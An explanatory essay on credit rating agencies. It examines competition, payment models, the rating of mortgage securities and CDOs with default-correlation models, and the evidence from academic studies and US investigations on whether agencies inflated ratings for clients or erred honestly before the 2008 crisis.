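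Better information alone should lower some ratings and raise others, so it explains a general increase only if S&P had previously been too cautious. That is possible, since an agency with little access to a company may rate it lower in case it has hidden problems. The two findings are also compatible, because an agency can get better at telling strong companies from weak ones while giving all of them slightly higher grades. An investor who compares bonds would benefit from the more accurate ranking, but a regulator who uses BBB- as a fixed cutoff would let in riskier bonds than before.

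### When Fitch became a serious rival

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings as Fitch grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed them to compare industries. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, sea, truck and pipeline transport it rose only from 12% to 15%.

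Moody's and S&P's ratings tended to rise where Fitch's market share rose more. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with ratings 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was significant only at the 10% level. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

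Ratings also became less informative as Fitch's share grew. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. It seems unlikely that Fitch simply grew in industries where defaults were hard to predict, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where it grew. Ratings shopping is not a good explanation either. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can add a Fitch rating but can't hide the other two.

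Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disagree in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, finding no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries that might affect both. The original effect was small and became less certain with more controls, so this finding seriously challenges the claim that competition raised ratings. It is less clear that these industry differences also explain why ratings became worse at predicting default.

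Evidence from other markets is mixed. An international study by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues found that global agencies' ratings became more inflated after the agencies lost market power (summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST, 2023). But a study of insurance company ratings, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that S&P's entry as a second agency made ratings more informative. Adding a second agency may be more useful than adding a third.

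### Agencies that investors pay

Some smaller agencies still charge investors. Xia (2014) studied one of them, Egan-Jones, in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in its credit risk, and S&P's upgrades and downgrades became more informative.

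This suggests the effect of competition depends on what the new agency is competing for. Fitch could take an issuer's business from S&P, while the main threat from Egan-Jones was that it could embarrass S&P by spotting trouble first. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen ones about to attract more attention from everyone, including S&P.

Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia (2013) compared issuer-paid Moody's with Rapid Ratings, another agency paid by subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a company's decline towards default. Stability has some value, because a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds has to sell a bond when its rating falls below that grade. A slow downgrade therefore isn't necessarily a favour to the issuer.

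A newer comparison, *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), finds no general advantage for either payment model. S&P's corporate bond ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the source of payment alone doesn't explain why one was stricter than Egan-Jones and the other less strict.

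An agency's owners may also influence its ratings, and charging investors for ratings would not remove this conflict. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when the issuer was a company in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference increased with the size of the investment and how long it had been held.

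### Many small clients or a few large ones

The agencies' traditional defence is that no client is worth losing their reputation over. According to an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2007, S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues". This is plausible for corporate bonds, because a single bond brings in little of an agency's revenue. In 2008, S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond. At that price, one such bond would have brought in about 0.01% of Moody's 2007 revenue of about $2.26 billion.

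Investors can also question a rating that looks too high, because listed companies publish accounts and their bonds have market prices. But it can take years to find out whether a rating was right, because many bonds take ten or 20 years to mature, and few default. Becker and Milbourn cite an earlier study of Moody's and S&P in 1997–2002 that found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. This defence is broadly convincing for corporate bonds, although it does not rule out the small increases in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found.

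The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model more broadly. It points out that higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs (which repackage loans or bonds). This is evidence that agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but an agency could raise every grade by three notches without changing the ranking.

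Reputation offers less protection when a few large clients supply most of the business. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers (the banks and lenders that put the deals together) accounted for 80% of the deals. For CDOs built on subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92%. Structured products made up 53% of Moody's revenue in early 2007. If they were as concentrated as the mortgage securities in the SEC sample, the top 12 arrangers would each have supplied an average of 3.5% of Moody's revenue. That is several hundred times the fee for one large corporate bond, but well below the 10% limit in today's SEC rules.

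The other protections were weaker too. These arrangers returned with new deals, so an agency that refused a high rating risked losing later fees as well. They could also prevent an agency from rating a deal by withholding information about the underlying loans, which let them shop for ratings in a way that most corporate bond issuers could not. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, agencies were most optimistic about each type of security when it earned them the most. Structured products brought in 2.5 times as much revenue as corporate bonds in 2005, but less than corporate bonds by 2009.

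Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said publicly that reputation mattered more in his business. But *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a 2007 memorandum in which he wrote that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades.

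## How did rating models turn risky mortgages into AAA securities?

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the pool, with a fixed order for taking losses. Investors who were last in line for losses could be fairly safe even if many of the loans were not. The rating agencies used statistical models to work out how much of each pool could be rated AAA. That share depended heavily on how likely borrowers were to default at the same time, and the agencies had little relevant data on that. Banks then pooled the riskier claims again in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which turned small errors in the first ratings into large ones.

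### Dividing up the losses

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with two bonds that each promise $1. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and issues two tranches, which also promise $1 each. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%) and the junior tranche a 19% chance. The expected loss on the pool is still 20 cents, but 19 of those cents now fall on the junior tranche.

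The senior tranche is safer than either bond only because one bond may still pay when the other defaults. If the two bonds always defaulted together, the senior tranche would have the same 10% chance of defaulting as each bond.

Adding bonds creates more safe tranches. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the tranches' chances of failing are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the pool is safer than the individual bonds.

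Banks did the same with thousands of mortgages. The table shows typical structures from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

| Tranche | Share of a mortgage security | Share of a CDO built from BBB mortgage tranches |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 76% |
| AA and A | 15% | 14% |
| BBB | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest tranches, which take the first losses | 2% | 4% |

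Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and gave 90% of them, by value, its top grade, Aaa. By contrast, fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues were AAA, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite.

### Pooling the risky slices again

The BBB tranche was 3% of a typical mortgage security, but CDO managers bought these tranches from many securities and pooled them. A $1 billion CDO would need the BBB tranches from about $33 billion of mortgages. Everything in the pool was rated BBB, yet 76% of the CDO was rated AAA. Charles Prince, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that securitization resembled a factory line, with subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) as the raw material.

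The two AAA tranches had very different exposure to losses. Suppose every mortgage pool behind the CDO loses the same percentage of its value. The lowest tranches of each mortgage security take losses up to 2% of the pool's value, and the BBB tranche takes the next 3%.

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche | Loss on the mortgage securities' AAA tranches |
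|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 4% | 67% | 56% | 0% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The mortgage securities' AAA tranches lose nothing until mortgage losses exceed 20%, while the CDO's AAA tranche goes from no loss to total loss as mortgage losses rise from about 2.7% to 5%. Actual deals often had other protection, such as surplus interest from the mortgages, so the exact percentages differed. The CDO's AAA rating also relied on some mortgage pools losing much less than others, which would reduce the CDO's losses.

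Most of the pools did badly at the same time. Just under 10% of the Aaa mortgage tranches issued in 2006 failed to make promised principal payments, according to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. For Aaa tranches of CDOs that held large amounts of mortgage securities, the figure was over 80%.

The three-bond example also shows how an error in the estimated default rate grows when tranches are repackaged. The middle tranche has a 2.8% chance of failing. A bank could combine the middle tranches from two pools and divide them into a junior and a senior tranche. The new senior tranche fails only if both middle tranches fail, which has a 0.08% chance (2.8% × 2.8%) if the pools are independent. If the bonds' true chance of default is 20% instead of 10%, the middle tranche's chance of failing rises to 10.4%, nearly four times the estimate, and the new senior tranche's rises to 1.08%,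 about 14 times the estimate.

A wrong assumption about correlation can do even more damage. If the bonds' 10% chance of default is right but the two middle tranches always fail together, the new senior tranche has a 2.8% chance of failing, which is 36 times the estimate.

### The default model

The agencies' software for rating CDOs used versions of the same statistical model, which Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, calls the market standard. In its simplest form, the model gives each loan a score:

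score = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × X

Y is a factor common to every loan, such as the state of the housing market. X is the borrower's own luck, which differs from loan to loan. Both are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the scores of any two loans is ρ (rho). A loan's score depends only on the borrower's own luck when ρ is 0 and only on the common factor when ρ is 1.

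A loan defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the loan's probability of default. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the bell curve below it. If p is 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

For a given value of Y, each loan's chance of default is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) ÷ √(1 − ρ)). In a very large pool, the good and bad luck of individual borrowers cancels out, so this is also the share of loans that default. Only Y remains uncertain. To find the default rate that the pool will exceed with a probability of 1 − q, one inserts the value of Y that is bad enough to occur with that probability, which is −Φ⁻¹(q). This gives:

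default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(q)) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

Suppose a AAA tranche may have at most a 0.1% chance of any loss, so q is 99.9% and Φ⁻¹(q) is 3.090. Suppose also that investors recover nothing on loans that default. If p is 5% and ρ is 0.05, the result is Φ((−1.645 + 0.691) ÷ 0.975), or Φ(−0.979), which is 16.4%. The lower tranches must therefore make up about 16% of the pool to absorb these losses, and the remaining 84% can be AAA.

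| Probability of default (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Protection needed | AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 16% | 84% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 38% | 62% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 27% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 54% | 46% |

If investors recovered half the value of each defaulted loan, the protection needed would be half as large.

The average loss is 5% of the pool in the first two rows. A higher correlation leaves the average unchanged but makes very large losses more likely, and only those losses reach a AAA tranche. If an agency assumes a ρ of 0.05 when the true value is 0.20, the tranche it rates AAA has a 4.3% chance of loss instead of 0.1%. If, in addition, the true probability of default is 10%, the chance of loss is 18%.

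### A small change in the inputs

Coval and colleagues used a similar model to test how far such errors could spread. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half its value if it defaulted. In each pool, the junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine (middle) tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. The mezzanine tranches had a 2.07% chance of default, which corresponded to the lowest investment-grade rating, and the senior tranches were rated AAA.

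They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool at the same points, assuming that defaults in different pools were unrelated. The new pool's mezzanine tranche qualified as AAA.

Raising the bonds' probability of default from 5% to 7.5% would have lowered their own rating only from BB+ to BB-. The original senior tranches stayed AAA, but the second-level mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At a default probability of 10%, that mezzanine tranche lost half its expected payoff and fell off the rating scale, while the original senior tranches fell only to the A range and lost just 0.01% of their expected payoff.

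Coval and colleagues give the correlation within each pool as 0.20, but their published default rates match a ρ of 0.04 in the model above, so their figure appears to be √ρ, the weight on the common factor. When they raised it to 0.60, which would be a ρ of 0.36, the second-level mezzanine tranche lost 25% of its expected payoff. They assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, so these results probably understate the losses such a tranche would suffer if house prices fell nationally.

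### Where the agencies got their inputs

From about 1996 until the end of 2006, Moody's rated subprime mortgage securities by first estimating a pool's average loss from features of the loans, such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. It then assumed a spread of possible losses around that average, with a narrower spread for pools that were larger or covered more of the country. From this it calculated each tranche's expected loss, which it compared with a benchmark for each rating. The method did not simulate the economy. For an Aaa rating, the benchmark was 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. No agency had enough experience with subprime lending to measure a risk that small.

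In 2003 Moody's introduced a model that tested each mortgage to borrowers with better credit against 1,250 economic scenarios. House prices in these scenarios rose by an average of about 4% a year. Moody's didn't begin phasing in a similar model for subprime loans until late 2006, so the scenarios can't explain most of its earlier subprime ratings. But the older method also relied on past loan performance, and the agencies had little data on how risky mortgages performed when house prices were flat or falling.

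By early 2009, US house prices had fallen 31% from their peak. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house. If prices rise by 4% a year, the house is worth about $225,000 after three years, and the family can sell it to repay the loan if it loses its income. If prices instead fall by 31%, the house is worth $138,000, too little to repay the loan. A national fall puts many borrowers in this position at once, so it makes defaults both more likely and more correlated.

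Fitch's model had a similar weakness, according to an investor quoted by Coval and colleagues. On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising at a low or mid single-digit rate, as they had for 50 years. When asked about a prolonged fall of 1% to 2% a year, Fitch said the model would "break down completely".

To rate CDOs, the agencies also needed to know how strongly defaults on different securities were related. Moody's used a mix of assumptions and historical data, according to the Commission's staff. Witt, who joined Moody's CDO group in 2000, says in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) that its model then treated defaults as independent. Moody's published a version with correlated defaults in 2004 and revised its correlation assumptions for structured securities in 2005. S&P assumed a correlation of 0.15 between US companies in the same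 industry and 0.05 between those in different industries.

The record of corporate defaults was longer but less relevant, because companies in different industries don't all depend on house prices the way mortgages do. The record for mortgage securities was very short. Structured securities became popular only in the late 1990s, and annual subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

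A short record is also likely to make lending look safer than it is. In the worked example with p at 5% and ρ at 0.20, the default rate is below its 5% average about 65% of the time, and the median rate is 3.3%. Someone who has seen only ordinary periods will tend to underestimate the average default rate. They will also see little sign of correlation, because it shows up most clearly in the rare periods when many borrowers default.

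The models could also be wrong because the loan data was wrong. If an appraiser values a $178,000 house at $200,000, a $160,000 loan appears to be 80% of the house's value when it is actually 90%. In one of Moody's examples, a 10-point rise in this ratio raised a pool's expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Inflated incomes on loan applications would also make borrowers look safer. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites an industry report that loans with suspected fraud increased by 30% in 2006.

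Some CDO ratings did not use information on individual loans. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart 2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, quotes an email to Frank Raiter, who ran mortgage ratings at S&P. In it, his colleague in charge of CDO ratings called any request for loan-level data "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE" and told Raiter to produce a credit estimate anyway.

An agency's CDO model usually took the default probability of each mortgage tranche from its existing rating. If the agency had rated the mortgage securities too generously, it carried the error into the CDO's rating. If only a rival had rated a tranche, the agency often lowered the rival's rating by a notch and used that, according to Barnett-Hart. Comparing the CDO's rating with the tranches' ratings would not reveal the error, since both relied on the same information.

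Better data would have taken years to collect, but the agencies could have treated their inputs as uncertain, as Coval and colleagues recommend. If an agency in the worked example thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20, with p at 5%, a AAA tranche needs protection of about 34%. That is much closer to the 38% needed at the higher correlation than to the 16% needed at the lower one, because nearly all the risk to the tranche comes from the possibility that the correlation is high. Only 66% of the pool can then be AAA, compared with 84% if the agency treats the lower correlation as certain.

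### Designing a deal to pass

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that the bankers who designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software. They could test a structure before asking for a rating and change the size of the tranches if the result fell short of the rating they wanted. They had a strong reason to do so, because the sale documents typically required each tranche to receive a particular rating.

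A bank earned more when a larger share of the deal was rated AAA, because investors accepted lower interest on the safest grade. The most profitable design therefore gave each tranche just enough protection to get its rating. Wojtowicz gives the example of a pool of 100 BBB- bonds, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.125 and half the value of defaulted bonds recovered. Under S&P's standards, a tranche needed 19.45% protection for a AAA rating and 17.08% for AA. A bank with this pool would start the AAA tranche at exactly 19.45%, leaving no margin for error in the model.

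The bank could also change what went into the pool. S&P's model assumed lower correlations between bonds from different industries or regions, so a more varied pool needed less protection. In the earlier example with p at 5%, lowering the modelled ρ from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the AAA share from 62% to 69%, which adds about $70 million of AAA debt on a $1 billion deal. Investors are no worse off if the variety really makes defaults less related, but if all the bonds depend on house prices, the AAA tranche is larger and the risk of a very large loss is the same.

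The choice of bonds could make a CDO's rating wrong even if the bonds' own ratings were right on average. Suppose two bonds are both rated BBB-, but investors demand a higher yield on one because they think it is riskier. The model treats them alike, but the CDO receives more interest from the higher-yielding one. A designer who keeps choosing the higher yield will fill the pool with bonds whose ratings are too generous. If the manager had not finished buying a deal's assets, Moody's modelled limits on the pool's average characteristics, which left the manager some freedom to choose such bonds after the deal was rated.

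Barnett-Hart found that subprime bonds in CDOs suffered larger downgrades than those outside CDOs, as one would expect if designers chose this way. She notes that the comparison is inconclusive because CDOs mostly bought mezzanine tranches, which did worst everywhere.

Inconsistent standards created another way to get a higher rating. S&P's 2005 software assumed a default probability of 0.168% for a seven-year AA+ asset-backed security but allowed 0.285% for a AAA CDO tranche. The analyst Mark Adelson pointed out in 2006 that a bank could, in principle, put just that AA+ security in a CDO and receive a AAA rating without changing its risk.

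Designers could also profit when a rating was correct, because it doesn't show whether a loss is likely to come in a recession, when investors can least afford it. A company can fail in good times because of a bad product, but a senior tranche of a large pool fails mainly when the whole economy or housing market is in trouble. Investors should therefore demand a higher yield on the tranche than on a corporate bond with the same rating. In Wojtowicz's example, the fair yield above a risk-free rate was 1.12 percentage points for a BBB- corporate bond, 3.21 for a BBB- CDO tranche and 7.50 for a BBB- tranche of a CDO built from other CDOs. A bank could make a tranche look like a bargain for its rating by paying somewhat more than the corporate bond did, while still paying much less than the risk justified.

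Witt argues that publishing the model let outsiders point out mistakes and notice when an agency departed from its method. Agencies did so when they allowed larger AAA tranches than their models supported. But Witt also accepts that issuers who know the method "will structure their issues to conform to it". Keeping the method secret would make this harder, though a bank could still learn much of it by submitting many deals. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation without the agency's data on individual assets, and across 916 CDOs its estimates of the AAA share had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the agency's model.

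## Were the assumptions bent for clients, or honestly wrong?

There is good evidence of both honest error and bending for clients. Few people in finance foresaw how far US house prices would fall, and that shared error probably caused most of the losses on mortgage CDOs. But the agencies also gave many deals larger AAA tranches than their own models supported, especially when a rival's model was more lenient. Either could cause heavy losses, so the most useful studies compare an agency's ratings with its own model, another department's work or a rival's assumptions.

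### Larger AAA tranches than the model supported

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the agency, but their later work identifies it as S&P. The share of each CDO that the model supported rating AAA had a correlation of 0.82 with the share from Griffin and Tang's own simple simulation, but only 0.49 with the share that S&P actually rated AAA.

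On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, and S&P gave one to 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call this difference an adjustment. It averaged 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of adjustments were upward. The average was lowest for deals issued in 2003 and 2004, then rose every year to 18.2 points in 2007. These figures come from a 2009 draft, but Griffin and Tang describe the same pattern in the version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2012.

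S&P made the largest upward adjustments to the deals with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and S&P granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was about zero. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agency that gave every deal a AAA share of about 75% would automatically make the largest adjustments to the deals with the lowest model results. But an agency that gives similar AAA shares to very different pools is not relying much on its model.

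Agencies say their rating committees also consider things like the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines, which could have given S&P good reasons to depart from the model. Together, these three factors explained less than 1% of the variation in adjustments beyond what Griffin and Tang could already explain. Deals with more assets backing their debt received smaller adjustments, when one would expect larger ones.

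A better objection is that the risk model was only one of two tests. S&P also looked at simulations of each deal's cash flows, and a deal with plenty of interest coming in might support a larger AAA tranche than the model alone implied. Griffin and Tang had cash-flow results for 408 deals. If this test were the reason for the adjustments, deals that passed it by a wider margin should have received larger adjustments, but they received smaller ones. This weakens the objection, though it doesn't show how much of the 12.1 points was unjustified.

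The deals' later performance is also evidence that S&P lacked good reasons for its adjustments. Deals with large adjustments had suffered more downgrades than others by July 2009, but they should have done no worse if S&P had noticed real strengths that the model missed. In the estimate with the most controls, an adjustment 10 points larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 21%.

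S&P had also loosened a standard inside the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's own default standard for AA. After that, most new deals met the AAA standard, but S&P kept applying the looser one to old deals. The draft estimates that this added only 2.7 percentage points of AAA. It also found that S&P was stricter than its published standard for tranches rated BBB and below, though these made up only about 5% of the rated debt. Together, the looser standard and the adjustments left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating.

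The adjustments do not explain which kinds of CDO collapsed, however. The table uses figures from the 2009 draft.

| What the CDO held | Deals | Average adjustment (percentage points) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 96 | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Corporate loans | 393 | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 373 | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 | 63.0% |

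CDOs of mortgage securities had the smallest adjustments and the most downgrades. In the earlier example of a CDO built from BBB mortgage tranches, if the AAA tranche had been 8.1 points smaller, it would have started to lose money when mortgage losses reached about 3.0% instead of 2.7%. Losses of 5% would still have wiped it out. S&P's departures from its model therefore mattered much less for these deals than the mistakes about mortgages already in the model and its inputs. Commercial pressure may have affected those too, but comparing S&P's ratings with its model can't show whether it did.

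### Two departments with the same model

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, a companion study by Griffin and Tang, compares the inputs that two departments of the same agency used. The ratings department dealt with the banks and assigned the first rating. The surveillance department monitored the deal afterwards and had no business to win. The sample is 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

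Both departments used the same model, but surveillance analysts assumed correlations that were 14.9% higher on average. They also judged average asset quality to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch better in only 9.9%.

This design helps test for motive because both departments worked for the same firm and could use the same history of house prices. If neither expected a national fall, both should have been too optimistic by about the same amount. Shared ignorance can't explain why the department that dealt with clients was more optimistic.

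The difference may have other causes. Managers who bought some of a CDO's assets after the rating may have chosen riskier ones than the ratings analysts expected. But the difference also appeared in deals whose pools were complete or nearly complete when rated, and before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. The difference in correlations was no larger when more time had passed between the two reports. The surveillance analysts may also have been more skilled, although Griffin and Tang report a common perception that ratings analysts had higher pay and more staff.

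The surveillance department's correlations also predicted later downgrades better than the ratings department's did. The more it raised the ratings department's figure, the more severe the later downgrades tended to be. The two departments' differences over asset quality did not predict downgrades. By the surveillance department's calculations, 19.7% of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that failed the test for that grade, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

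The two departments' results were still close. According to an earlier draft of the same study, using the surveillance department's figures would have reduced the average AAA share from 67.5% to 66.0%. The study is good evidence that dealing with clients affected the assumptions, but the surveillance department must have shared most of the error that led to the losses.

### Matching the other agency

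If issuers shop among honest agencies, a deal with one AAA rating should be riskier than a deal with two, because a second agency may have refused to rate it AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for this in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). Tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But most of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings, so they doubted that shopping had caused the collapse.

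Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite in a sample of 2,790 CDOs. Investors accepted slightly lower yields on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, but those deals did worse. The odds of a formal default event were about 63% lower for deals that only one of the two had rated, after controlling for the yield and the type and year of the deal. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang followed downgrades until June 2010, by which time many more had happened. They also studied the CDOs' own tranches, whereas they say Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities that CDOs held. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rater, so these may have been unusual in other ways.

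Stronger evidence of catering comes from 716 deals for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates differed by an average of 30% for default probability and 57% for correlation. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions into S&P's model, the AAA share of a deal differed by an average of 6 percentage points. But in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% of the debt by value.

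The agencies reached the same ratings by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more of a deal to be rated AAA than S&P's model did, S&P added about 7 points to its own result. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5. A banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to accept, although the agencies did not discuss deals with each other. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

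The same pattern could arise innocently if S&P had information outside its model that brought it closer to Moody's view. S&P also granted less AAA than its model allowed when Moody's model was stricter, which competition for clients would not require. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed tranches to fit Moody's model and then asked S&P to accept them, so they sometimes asked for less AAA than S&P would have allowed. Final AAA shares were closer to Moody's model than to S&P's, by an average of about 2 points.

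The later downgrades suggest that the agencies' upward adjustments reflected catering to clients more than useful extra information. Both agencies were more likely to downgrade deals for which they had made large upward adjustments. Where S&P had originally judged the assets to be riskier than Moody's had, it tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did. The agencies' disagreements therefore contained information about risk that investors could not see from two identical AAA ratings.

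### Warnings in the mortgage data

Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery (2010) studied ratings of the mortgage securities themselves and found that standards declined between 2005 and 2007, as Griffin and colleagues report. They also built a statistical model that predicted missed payments from data on individual loans. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) reports that the model's predictions were strongly correlated with later defaults, which suggests that the ratings left out some information available at the time.

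This finding undercuts part of the claim that nobody could have known. Analysts may have been unable to foresee a national crash, but they could have seen which pools were likely to do worst in one. The finding is weaker evidence of why they missed this, because an agency might neglect loan data to please a client, or because it has too few analysts or an old model.

Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan (2012) found that large issuers received more favourable ratings on their mortgage securities than small ones did, and that the large issuers' securities later did worse. This is what we would expect if agencies favoured the clients who brought the most business, though large issuers may also have been better at designing securities to pass the agencies' models. Investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' deals, so they seem to have been at least partly aware of the extra risk. By contrast,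 Griffin and colleagues found no sign that CDO yields reflected the agencies' adjustments.

Bankers may have exploited ratings that the agencies gave in good faith. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer compared the securities in 528 CDOs with other securities that had the same initial rating. Those in CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely. They still did at least 50% worse after controlling for initial yield and other visible features. This fits the earlier account of CDO designers picking securities with overly generous ratings.

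### The case for honest error

S&P defended itself in *Standard & Poor's Says Civil Lawsuit Threatened By DOJ* (February 2013), when the US Justice Department was about to sue it. S&P said it had reviewed the same subprime data as everyone else, including government officials who said in 2007 that the problems seemed contained. It quoted testimony from David Ruder, a former SEC chairman, that the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the main market participants had all failed to predict the collapse. S&P also pointed out that it had downgraded 400 mortgage securities in 2006, more than in any earlier year.

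The banks' own losses support this account. Benmelech and Dlugosz list about $520 billion of write-downs by financial institutions, including about $380 billion by North American and European banks. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite research by Larry Cordell and colleagues, who argued that most dealers probably did not know how risky CDOs were, since they kept many of the most senior tranches themselves.

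Bankers also risked their own money. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) examined the home purchases of managers who worked in mortgage securitization. They found that the managers generally did not sell their houses or avoid buying before the crash, although one would expect them to if they had seen it coming.

The house purchases are better evidence of honest error than the banks' holdings. A bank might keep a tranche because it can't find a buyer, or because the AAA rating lowers the capital it must hold. An employee buying a home has no client to please. But both the purchases and the holdings are evidence about bankers, not rating analysts. Also, people whose income depends on rising house prices may find it easy to believe that prices will rise.

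S&P's argument that another agency gave the same rating to every CDO in the government's case is weaker. The agreement would be reassuring if the agencies had judged the deals independently, but they often reached the same ratings by departing from their own models.

A shared mistake about house prices also can't explain several findings. The mistake would already be in S&P's model, so it doesn't explain why S&P rated more debt AAA than the model supported. S&P made its largest average adjustments for CDOs of corporate loans, which depended much less on house prices. The mistake doesn't explain why the ratings department made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, or why each agency's adjustments were related to its rival's model.

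Before the lawsuits, there was little direct evidence of intent. Griffin and Tang wrote in 2009 that the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million the SEC examined. Later investigations found much more evidence.

### What the investigators found

In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the US Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from investment banks, but also inaccurate models and a lack of resources for rating and surveillance. These causes are hard to separate, because an agency may neglect its models either because it is short of staff or because it expects to lose business if it improves them.

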